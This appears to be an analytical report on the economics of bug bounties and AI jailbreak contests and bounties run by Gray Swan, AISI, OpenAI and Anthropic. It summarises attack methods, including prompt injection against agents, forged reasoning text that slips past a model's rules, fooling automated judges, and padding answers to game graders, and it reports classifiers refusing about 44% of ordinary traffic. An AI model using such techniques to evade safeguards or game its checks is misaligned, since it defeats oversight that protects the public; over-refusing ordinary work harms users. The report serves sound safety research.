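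The number of reports usually falls as a programme ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries peak within weeks of launch. The rate then falls roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By this formula, the rate in week 10 is about 40% of the rate in week 1, and after a year it is about 21%. Some programmes are exceptions, such as Twitter's, which received bugs at an almost constant rate.

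Each researcher also runs out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls faster than the rewards rise, so researchers earn more by switching to a different programme. A company therefore gains more from attracting new researchers than from keeping its existing ones busy. In these data, doubling the number of researchers went with slightly more than double the number of bugs.

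It is less clear whether new programmes take researchers away from old ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies might be more likely to join the platform when it is busy, which would distort this comparison. To isolate the effect of new programmes, they used recent publicised data breaches, which prompt companies to start bounties, and found no significant loss to the old programmes. But another version of the study, also called *Hacking for Good*, finds that new programmes reduce reports to existing ones, and does not confirm that reports decline as programmes age. The results evidently depend on how one models the data. Even Sridhar and Ng's fullest model leaves more than 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

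### Invalid and duplicate reports

According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many hackers as invitation-only ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. The average participant in a public programme therefore sends about three times as many invalid reports. At Google, most reports never lead to a confirmed bug, and the vast majority of new researchers never find one.

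AI has probably made this worse since most of these data were collected. Wang and colleagues describe an influx of "slop" in 2025, when people began using AI tools to write bug reports, and a load on reviewers that sometimes became critical. A writing tool reduces the effort of sending a bad report more than the effort of finding a real flaw, so even the low validity rates of earlier years may be too optimistic for a programme starting now.

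Duplic reports are a different problem, because the person who sends one may have done good work. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Even after they excluded repeat reports by the same person, duplicates made up 15% of valid reports for Chromium and 21% for Firefox. Companies typically pay nothing for duplicates, but economists can use them to measure how often bugs are rediscovered.

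### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Estimates of how often vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered range from under 1% to 40%. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of the vulnerabilities in their data had more than one independent discoverer, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Their first version, which they described in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, gave 15% to 20% within a year, but they revised the estimate a few months later. Atefi and colleagues found a share of about 9% for the stable releases of Chromium and Firefox, which ordinary people use.

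Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, studied a private group's collection of exploits, which are working methods of attack, for flaws the public did not know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would discover and disclose such a flaw was under 1% in 90 days and 5.7% in a year, though 40% became public over the lifetime of the collection. (The VEP is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.)

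Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different lengths of time. If a company repairs a flaw in two weeks, a second person has little time to find it. In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.6% of flaws in stable releases but only 4.3% of those in development releases, the unfinished versions used for testing. However, Google took 81 days on average to patch the stable flaws and 12 days to patch the others. Per day of exposure, rediscovery was about three times as frequent in the development releases, even though fewer outsiders were reporting flaws in them. For Firefox, the same calculation gives nearly equal daily rates.

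The datasets also contain different kinds of flaw. Bounty records cover flaws that at least one outsider or employee found and reported, often in browsers that many people were searching. RAND's collection came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and Lawfare warns that it is small and may be unusual. RAND's collection also records when a flaw became public, so it misses any rival who found the same flaw and kept quiet. The exploits in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average, but according to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, with no pattern that would let anyone predict which.

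These rates imply very different embargoes. If publishing an unpatched flaw does 0.3 times as much harm as one hostile finder would do in secret, and hostile finders appear as often as the other finders in each dataset, the simple formula for the best embargo gives up to six years at RAND's yearly rate, about ten months at the rate for stable Chromium releases, and about 100 days at the rate for development releases. All three are longer than the usual 90-day deadline, so on these assumptions the danger of rediscovery would not justify that deadline by itself. The stronger argument for the deadline is that it makes companies patch faster.

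Rediscoveries cluster early, although the formula assumes a constant daily risk. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure. Patching explains some of this, since nobody can rediscover a flaw that no longer exists. But Atefi and colleagues also saw rediscoveries decline over time among flaws that were still unpatched. They suggest that several people quickly find a limited pool of easy flaws, while the others may stay hidden for a long time. A company therefore reduces the risk most by patching within the first few weeks. If a flaw has gone several months without a second report, another month of secrecy is probably less dangerous.

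All of this assumes that what honest finders discover is a guide to what hostile ones discover. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had used, and these differed from the ones bounty hunters reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component in which outside reporters seldom reported flaws. A low rate of duplicate reports is therefore weak evidence that attackers have not found a flaw.

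### Which findings carry over to jailbreaks

Unlike many jailbreaks, the flaws that software bounties pay for stay the same until someone fixes them, and a reviewer can check them. The rediscovery rates depend heavily on these properties, because counting rediscoveries requires knowing when two people have found the same flaw. For jailbreaks, the count would depend mostly on how broadly the developer defines a duplicate, so neither 5.7% a year nor 12.7% overall is a sensible estimate. The relevant measure for an embargo is how soon someone else finds any technique with the same effect, which may be very soon for a model that inexpensive automated searches can break.

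Reports of software bugs decline as a programme ages, partly because each repair removes a flaw and the remaining ones are harder to find. If an AI developer's patches block only the reported prompts, the supply of jailbreaks hardly shrinks, and reports could continue at the same rate for years without the model becoming much safer. But reports also fall because researchers get bored or find newer targets, and this should happen with jailbreaks too. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing researchers' attention to major software updates, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards. An AI developer could do the same whenever it releases a model or replaces a classifier.

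Google's results for Tier 0 depend more on clear rules than on permanent flaws. Researchers could see in the published table which domains paid up to $101,010 and search those. The harm from a jailbreak is harder to grade in advance, so a high advertised maximum may attract fewer people. But high-merit reports also increased at Google, even though that label depends on reviewers' judgement. Researchers can therefore respond to a reward without a perfectly objective test, provided they trust the reviewers.

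The findings about researchers should transfer best to jailbreak bounties. Sridhar and Ng report that the top 7% of hackers accounted for nearly 40% of valid submissions. If skill at jailbreaking is similarly concentrated, a developer should care more about attracting a few excellent people than about attracting many. Fear of legal trouble does not depend on the kind of flaw, and open entry will attract poor reports whatever the bounty covers. Poor reports may be an even bigger problem for jailbreak bounties, since anyone who can type into a chatbot can look for a jailbreak.

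## Prize contests for breaking language models

A prize contest lasts only a few weeks, about as long as the initial period when reports to a software bounty usually come fastest. It pays for successful attacks from a fixed pool of money. The organiser chooses the models and a list of behaviours to elicit, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Entrants try attacks on the organiser's website and submit those that seem to work. A judge, usually automatic, accepts or rejects each submission, and a scoring rule sets the prize money for accepted ones, often called breaks. Because the attacks are made on its website, the organiser also sees failed attempts, which bounty hunters seldom report.

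*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early large contest in which entrants tried to override an application's instructions and make the model produce a specific output. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. A fixed target makes entries easy to judge, but hitting it shows only that an attacker can take control of the model, not that the model would give dangerous help.

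Later contests rewarded different things. In LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack a simulated email assistant, Microsoft (2024) invited adaptive attacks by telling entrants which defences they would face. Harder levels earned more points, and speed only broke ties. In September 2024, Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, offered $40,000 for jailbreaking as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that some Chinese open-source models were jailbroken within minutes, while the best-defended models usually lasted about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

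### Gray Swan's 2025 contest on AI agents

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a much larger contest on AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a shopping site. Entrants attacked 22 models under code names in 44 simulated scenarios. Some scenarios required direct attacks through the chat, and others required prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on all the target behaviours.

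A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and three language models voted on matters that needed judgement. Entrants could appeal to a stronger model, and then to a person at AISI. Some entrants fooled the automatic judges instead of the agent. One task was to make an agent speak French against its instructions, and an entrant had it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and an entrant convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the price seemed fair. The judges accepted both attempts, so the figure of 62,000 is somewhat too high. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge when they later selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark.

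The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided $171,800 as follows:

- $86,000 went to the people with the most breaks, in weekly and overall rankings.
- $45,000 was for sharing out equally among breaks, up to a limit.
- $25,800 paid for $300 bonuses, each for the first person to break one model on every behaviour in that week's batch.
- $10,000 went to people who found the most harmless requests that the agents refused.
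- $5,000 went to newcomers, at $100 each.

Each entrant could count one break per behaviour per model. A second technique for the same behaviour therefore earned nothing, while one technique that worked on 40 behaviours earned credit 40 times. The rules rewarded breadth and speed, and the best entrants responded accordingly. The top five all finished with exactly 924 breaks, according to Gray Swan (2025), and speed decided their order. They had probably broken everything available to them. (The full grid has 22 × 44 = 968 combinations, but Gray Swan added two of the models late.)

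The prize for harmless requests is unusual and worth copying, because false positives are one of the main drawbacks of a patch. It was also the only category whose rules required each person's entries to differ meaningfully from one another.

### OpenAI's contest for new flaws

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in it. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the flaws had to be "novel". According to the news site Turkmenportal, teams of up to five had 21 days to make a single submission, and a panel of experts from OpenAI and other laboratories would award ten prizes of $50,000. A submission could cover up to five distinct issues and had to include a public account of how the team found them, according to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*,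 a reposted description of the contest.

Under these rules, another variant of a known trick was worthless, and a team did better by explaining why its attack worked. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), though the ranking it describes has only a little over 600 places. The winners and runners-up presented their work at the closing symposium. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner highlights a project by Charles Ye and a colleague, who got past the model's rules with text that imitated its own reasoning. They also examined the model's internal activity and found that the model processed the forged text much as it processed its own reasoning about policy. Durner reports that the finding carried over to o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model.

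Counting successful breaks would not have provided that explanation. But expert judging is slow, and a team that placed eleventh got no prize money, however serious its findings were. Teams also had no financial reason to report before the deadline. Late reporting mattered less than it would for a commercial chatbot, because OpenAI could not have patched the copies that people had already downloaded.

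### The Arena since late 2025

Gray Swan's next large contest, in late 2025, dealt only with prompt injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The company has since repeated the contest several times with new scenarios and newer models.

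In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with IPI Black, a $300,000 contest. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, calls it a bug bounty, but it was a prize contest because it lasted three weeks and had a fixed fund. Entrants attacked agents running in the kind of software that real products use. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week, so entrants with a ready-made technique had to keep adapting it. A person had to supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan said it would bar anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

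Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. He put the Arena's community at about 15,000, based on membership of its chat channel, and said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of effort. In December Gray Swan (2026) gave a figure of more than 23,000. Both numbers are poor measures of how many people are actually attacking models. In the late-2025 contest, the 50 busiest entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity and of the successful attacks. Skill or persistence therefore seems even more concentrated here than in software bounties, and a larger prize fund may mostly raise the earnings of the same few dozen people.

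### Prize money per successful attack

| Contest | Prize fund | Successes | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and AISI, spring 2025 | $171,800 | about 62,000 breaks | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | 8,648 breaks | $4.63 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $500,000 | at most 50 winning issues | at least $10,000 |

IPI Black is missing because Kahn wrote about it as it opened, when there were no successes to count.

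The $2.77 in prize money per success is a poor estimate of what a serious jailbreak costs, partly because the prizes did not cover the entrants' time. If an attempt took one minute on average, the 1.8 million attempts in spring 2025 took 30,000 hours, and the prizes came to less than $6 an hour. At $50 an hour, the work would have cost $1.5 million, or about $24 per success. Only 161 people won anything. Many entrants seem to compete partly for enjoyment, like the searchers with negative costs in Gersbach and colleagues' model. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a Balkan edition of Forbes, describes a security engineer who began jailbreaking models for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year.

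The 62,000 breaks also include many repeats. They cover at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour, an average of at least 64 breaks per combination. Dividing the fund by combinations rather than by breaks gives about $177 each, which is a better estimate of what the organisers paid to learn that a particular model could fail in a particular way.

Even $177 buys only a narrow jailbreak, and often one that does little harm. The forbidden behaviours included doing a pupil's homework, for example. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is far more serious, and usually has to defeat safety classifiers too. The averages also combine models with very different success rates. In spring 2025, one chat in 68 succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, compared with one in 15 against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

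OpenAI's figure of $10,000 is no better a measure of difficulty, because the company set the prizes before anyone had entered and would have paid the same for ten easy discoveries as for ten hard ones.

### Duplication and transfer

In the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but an attack with one word changed counted as new. They later grouped the successful attacks by similarity of wording. The largest group had 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person submitted all 63, and the last 60 would add little to a reader's understanding of the technique.

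A larger collection of attacks can even make a worse patch. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool and 4,282 from another. They then tested both versions with new attacks on 40 tasks. In their worst results, the version trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 tasks and the other on 11. The sample is small, but the version trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools rewording a few tricks. They responded by giving the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it had not used before, and contest organisers could do the same for entrants.

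Different groups also keep finding the same idea. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning was a common technique in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest and the basis of Ye's project that summer, and it had the highest success rate of any technique in the late-2025 contest. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, later found a version of it. These discoveries may not have been independent, since Zou and colleagues had described the technique publicly in July 2025. Still, if a developer keeps one such prompt secret, the idea behind it is unlikely to stay secret for long.

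Contests also provide unusually good evidence on whether attacks transfer between models, because organisers can test an attack that worked on one model against all the others. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 successful attacks. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the spring contest, which included direct attacks as well as prompt injection. They also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

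The percentages for Opus rest on few attacks, and each attack ran only once per model. Some attacks failed when repeated on the model they had first broken. But the difference is large. It means that the developer with the best-defended model receives the reports that most endanger other companies' users, and may have little commercial reason to pass them on.

Successes in this contest rose roughly in line with attempts, without the slowdown seen in software bounties. But entrants could reuse a template once they had found it, so the steady rate of successes does not show that they kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

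### Attackers and safeguards that contests miss

The models in a contest often have weaker protection than the products the public uses. For the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their separate safety filters, and it disabled extended reasoning on most of the models. This allows a fair comparison of the models' own training, but it leaves out the filters, which have lately done the most to stop universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 was an exception because participants had to get past its safety classifiers. Fredrikson says that every model on the public Arena now has guardrails, while unguarded models sometimes appear in private contests, where vetted participants sign NDAs.

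In other respects, the contest was easier than a real attack. Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That holds only if real attackers are no better than the entrants. OpenAI later tested GPT-Red on a replica of the contest, having trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest projects of that kind. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), while human testers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI was evaluating its own tool, but the wide gap suggests that a well-funded attacker could do much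 better than a crowd. Gray Swan's 2025 rules kept the contest fair by forbidding automated tools, but they also excluded the method such an attacker would use.

Contest results also leave out attacks that people held back. The highest earner among the top ten in spring 2025 won $9,262 in total. Someone with a technique that could earn $35,000 from a developer's bounty, or that was useful for crime, had good reason not to type it into a platform that records everything. Contest results therefore show that certain attacks exist, but a low success rate is only weak evidence that stronger ones don't.

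### What organisers publish

Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks from the spring 2025 contest to the developers that co-sponsored it, but kept the resulting benchmark private. Zou and colleagues say the benchmark is private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models to pass it. The published results don't identify seven of the 22 models or their developers, at the developers' request.

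After the late-2025 contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Gray Swan publicly released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. This sensibly limits the harm to users of other models, but it does not protect Qwen's users. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) went further and released the prompts from Microsoft's contest as a dataset for testing defences, which was less risky because the target was a simulated assistant.

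Entrants have less control over their work. Gray Swan's general terms give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share submissions for any purpose. The rules of the spring 2025 contest said that Gray Swan did not train its own defences on entrants' attacks, but Forbes later reported that the company uses Arena data to train both an automated attacker and a commercial filter. Gray Swan may have changed its policy, or the promise may have covered only that contest.

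Entrants can eventually publish their attacks, which many NDAs would not allow. In the spring 2025 contest, they had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended, regardless of whether any developer had patched its model by then.

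## Developers' own bounties for universal jailbreaks

Gray Swan's contests mostly tested models without the separate safety classifiers that protect the public versions. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own bounties on models with these classifiers, and pay people who get a protected model to answer a fixed set of dangerous questions.

When OpenAI began paying for reports of security flaws in 2023, it at first left model safety issues out of the bounty and asked people to report them through a separate form, because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks on August 8, 2024. It had already been paying some invited researchers for reports of safety flaws in a chatbot's output, although Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers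 to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found them.

### From application to payment

To apply, a researcher sends the developer a short account of her experience. In 2025 OpenAI also asked for a 150-word plan. If the developer accepts her, she signs an NDA and gets access to the model. Vetting keeps out some people who might misuse a jailbreak and limits the number of worthless reports. The open-source project curl, which accepted reports from anyone, ended its software bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable ones, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

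The developer then gives the participant the questions. For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic wrote ten about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, choosing questions whose answers would not be dangerous to reveal. The participant has to find a technique that gets the model to answer all of them.

A bounty program needs a way to judge whether an answer is detailed enough to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method. A model with no training to refuse answered each question, and a language model turned its answers into a list of key facts. Another language model then scored the participant's answer by how many of those facts it contained. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the first model's answers.

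For most of the programme, participants could submit their answers, learn which had passed, and try once more. The payment increased with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded dangerous questions so innocently that the answers were no longer very dangerous. Others got the model to write at great length, which made the listed facts more likely to appear. Sharma and colleagues therefore think that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of the unguarded model. A developer that grades this way may pay for techniques that expose weaknesses in its grader more than in its safeguards.

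### Anthropic's bounties since 2024

Anthropic received 800 applications in 2024 and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained passing answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

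Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, based on usage logs and a survey, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey, so the bounties themselves came to about $20 an hour.

The defence was impressive but impractical, because the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a software error had let the model write up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after a classifier flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but attackers can exploit such errors too, which is a good reason to test the whole system.

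In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. The challenge probably used the more practical classifiers Anthropic had developed by then, which increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

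The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post that shares the paper's title. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't pass it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It considered another borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the technique for some other questions.

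Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, including $25,000 to two who had not qualified for either advertised prize. Researchers deciding whether to spend weeks on a future challenge can't count on such generosity.

Entrants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned quickly from the automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defences. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions.

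In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a new round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants tested unreleased classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, so the company could fix weaknesses before customers relied on the system.

Anthropic now runs a standing programme that accepts applications and reports all year. It pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of harmful biology questions, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic alone decides the amount, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the same classifiers as the public version. The programme's stated aims include checking whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks and giving people a central place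 to report jailbreaks already circulating in public. Its description gives no totals for participants or payments.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a $25,000 prize for the first person to find one prompt that, in a new conversation, would get answers to all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would earn $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

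Two months later, OpenAI offered the same prizes for GPT-5 but added that the prompt must not trigger moderation (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). This makes the task harder, because the jailbreak must avoid detection as well as get answers. The condition makes sense if triggering moderation would lead OpenAI to stop the attacker in time. But a jailbreak that triggers moderation can still be dangerous if the attacker gets the answer before OpenAI closes the account.

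For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the number of questions to five. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) no longer lists a prize for using several prompts. The bounty covered only Codex Desktop, one of the applications where people could use the model.

On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for jailbreaks of either GPT-5.5 or the newer GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 went out of scope after July 27, so a jailbreak that works only on GPT-5.5 no longer earns a reward, even if people still use the model.

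OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people took part in any of these bounties, how long they worked or whether anyone won. When it doubled the reward, it did not say whether anyone had claimed the previous one. It may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, because it wanted to compete with Anthropic's $35,000, or because it expected a jailbreak of a more capable model to do more harm. Outsiders can't learn much about a model's defences from an unclaimed prize without knowing how many hours people spent on it, because it may be that few people tried.

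### How the designs differ

| Bounty | Top reward | Questions | Who can earn the top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $15,000 | 10, weapons of mass destruction | Anyone who answers all ten |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | 8, chemical | First universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Weapons of mass destruction, number not stated | Verified universal jailbreaks |
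| Anthropic, standing | $35,000 | Biology, number not stated | Each novel universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, July and September 2025 | $25,000 | 10, biology and chemistry | First full success with one prompt |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | 5, biology | First full success with one prompt |
| OpenAI, standing | $50,000 | Biology, number not stated | Not stated whether only the first |

A bounty can be worth much more to a researcher if the developer pays for every novel jailbreak instead of only the first. Suppose she thinks she has a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak, and that even if she succeeds, someone else will have been first half the time. A $25,000 prize for the first success is then worth $1,250 to her, or 25 hours of work at $50 an hour. If the developer pays up to $35,000 for every novel jailbreak, the same 10% chance is worth up to $3,500, or 70 hours. It is worth less if the developer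 often rejects jailbreaks as duplicates or pays much less than the maximum for most of them.

The first success may also not be the most useful. In February 2025, the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge did so without a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had ended the challenge then, it might not have learned about the universal jailbreak that came later.

After Anthropic published its 2024 results, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) said he was disappointed that the goal had been a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for such partial successes, so his objection is to the headline result, which counted them all as failures to find a universal jailbreak.

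Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, and the steps were independent, he would get all the answers he needed for a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. For five steps, he would succeed 8% of the time. (Their own model also gives the attacker some benefit from partial answers.)

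But this arithmetic probably understates the danger of partial success. Only four reports contained passing answers to the hardest of Anthropic's questions, while more than 30 contained passing answers to the easiest. An attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak if a textbook covers the steps that the model refuses to explain, and he may also combine several techniques. Partial payments give a developer a chance to learn about these cases. Anthropic's sliding scale makes such payments more predictable than OpenAI's policy, under which it may pay something at its discretion.

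OpenAI has a better justification for requiring a single prompt, because a novice can copy a prompt that works on every question and share it with thousands of others, whereas reworking a method for each question takes some skill. But the participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty often worked gradually through a long conversation, or split a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. Now that OpenAI has dropped the separate prize for several prompts, there is no fixed reward for breaking the model in either of these ways.

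The rules also need to cover prompts that work only sometimes. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March leaves jailbreaks to the private programmes, but it requires certain attacks on AI agents to work at least half the time. OpenAI gave no such threshold when it announced the biology bounties. If a prompt works half the time on each of five questions, independently, it will get all five answered in a single pass only 3% of the time, but 85% of the time with five tries per question. The number of tries allowed can therefore matter more than the number of questions.

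A short testing period concentrates people's attention but may end before anyone succeeds. Anthropic would have reported that nobody passed its public challenge if it had lasted five days instead of seven. A standing programme gives people time to develop an attack and lets them test each new version of the classifiers, but interest may fade, as it usually does in software bounties. Anthropic also runs occasional targeted rounds on classifiers it has not yet released, which gives researchers a reason to return.

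Both companies have narrowed the subjects their bounties cover. Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, mentioned cybersecurity as well as weapons of mass destruction, although the ten questions were all about weapons. Both standing programmes now cover only biology, and Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks through a separate channel that pays nothing. A narrow scope makes grading easier, because a few specialists can write the questions and check the answers. It also gives someone who finds a jailbreak for cyberattacks less reason to report it, even if the same technique would work on biology with a little more effort.

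A fixed list of questions has a similar weakness. A participant can adjust her technique until it works on all ten questions, but it may then fail on an eleventh. The developer could hold back a few questions and test each submitted technique on them. This would make it harder to win with a technique that works only on the known questions, and would measure universality more directly.

### Comparison with rewards for security flaws

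In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws. The largest possible payment is now about $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than three times the $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Reaching that maximum would take an exceptional finding with every bonus, and Clubic notes that OpenAI gave the figure as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone. The difference therefore does not mean that OpenAI considers a security flaw three times as serious as a universal jailbreak.

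OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding. It raised this maximum from $20,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. The published total of $171,925 implies another multiplier of 1.15 for the researcher's loyalty level.

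An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT has a base reward of up to $30,000. In OpenAI's example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click would earn $51,577 with the same bonuses, up from $6,500. The new amount is almost the same as the reward for a universal jailbreak. Payments have sometimes been much lower. Researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, according to Punto Informatico.

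Security bounties and jailbreak bounties pay for different information. A security report shows that an attacker can do something specific, such as take over an account, and a good one helps engineers find and fix the faulty code. A universal jailbreak shows that the safeguards fail to recognise some harmful requests, which is harder to fix. A stolen ChatGPT account directly harms OpenAI's customer, whereas a biological attack would mostly harm other people, so commercial interest alone would lead OpenAI to pay too little for jailbreaks.

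The new security rules also reduce the incentive to hold back a finding until rewards rise, because OpenAI will pay the difference to anyone who received a security bounty in the 30 days before the increase. In July 2026, by contrast, someone who had kept a GPT-5.5 jailbreak since April could get $50,000 for it instead of $25,000, and OpenAI did not mention a similar top-up for earlier winners in its announcement that month. Anyone considering a report to the standing programme may now wonder whether they would earn more by waiting.

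### What 1,000 hours without a success can show

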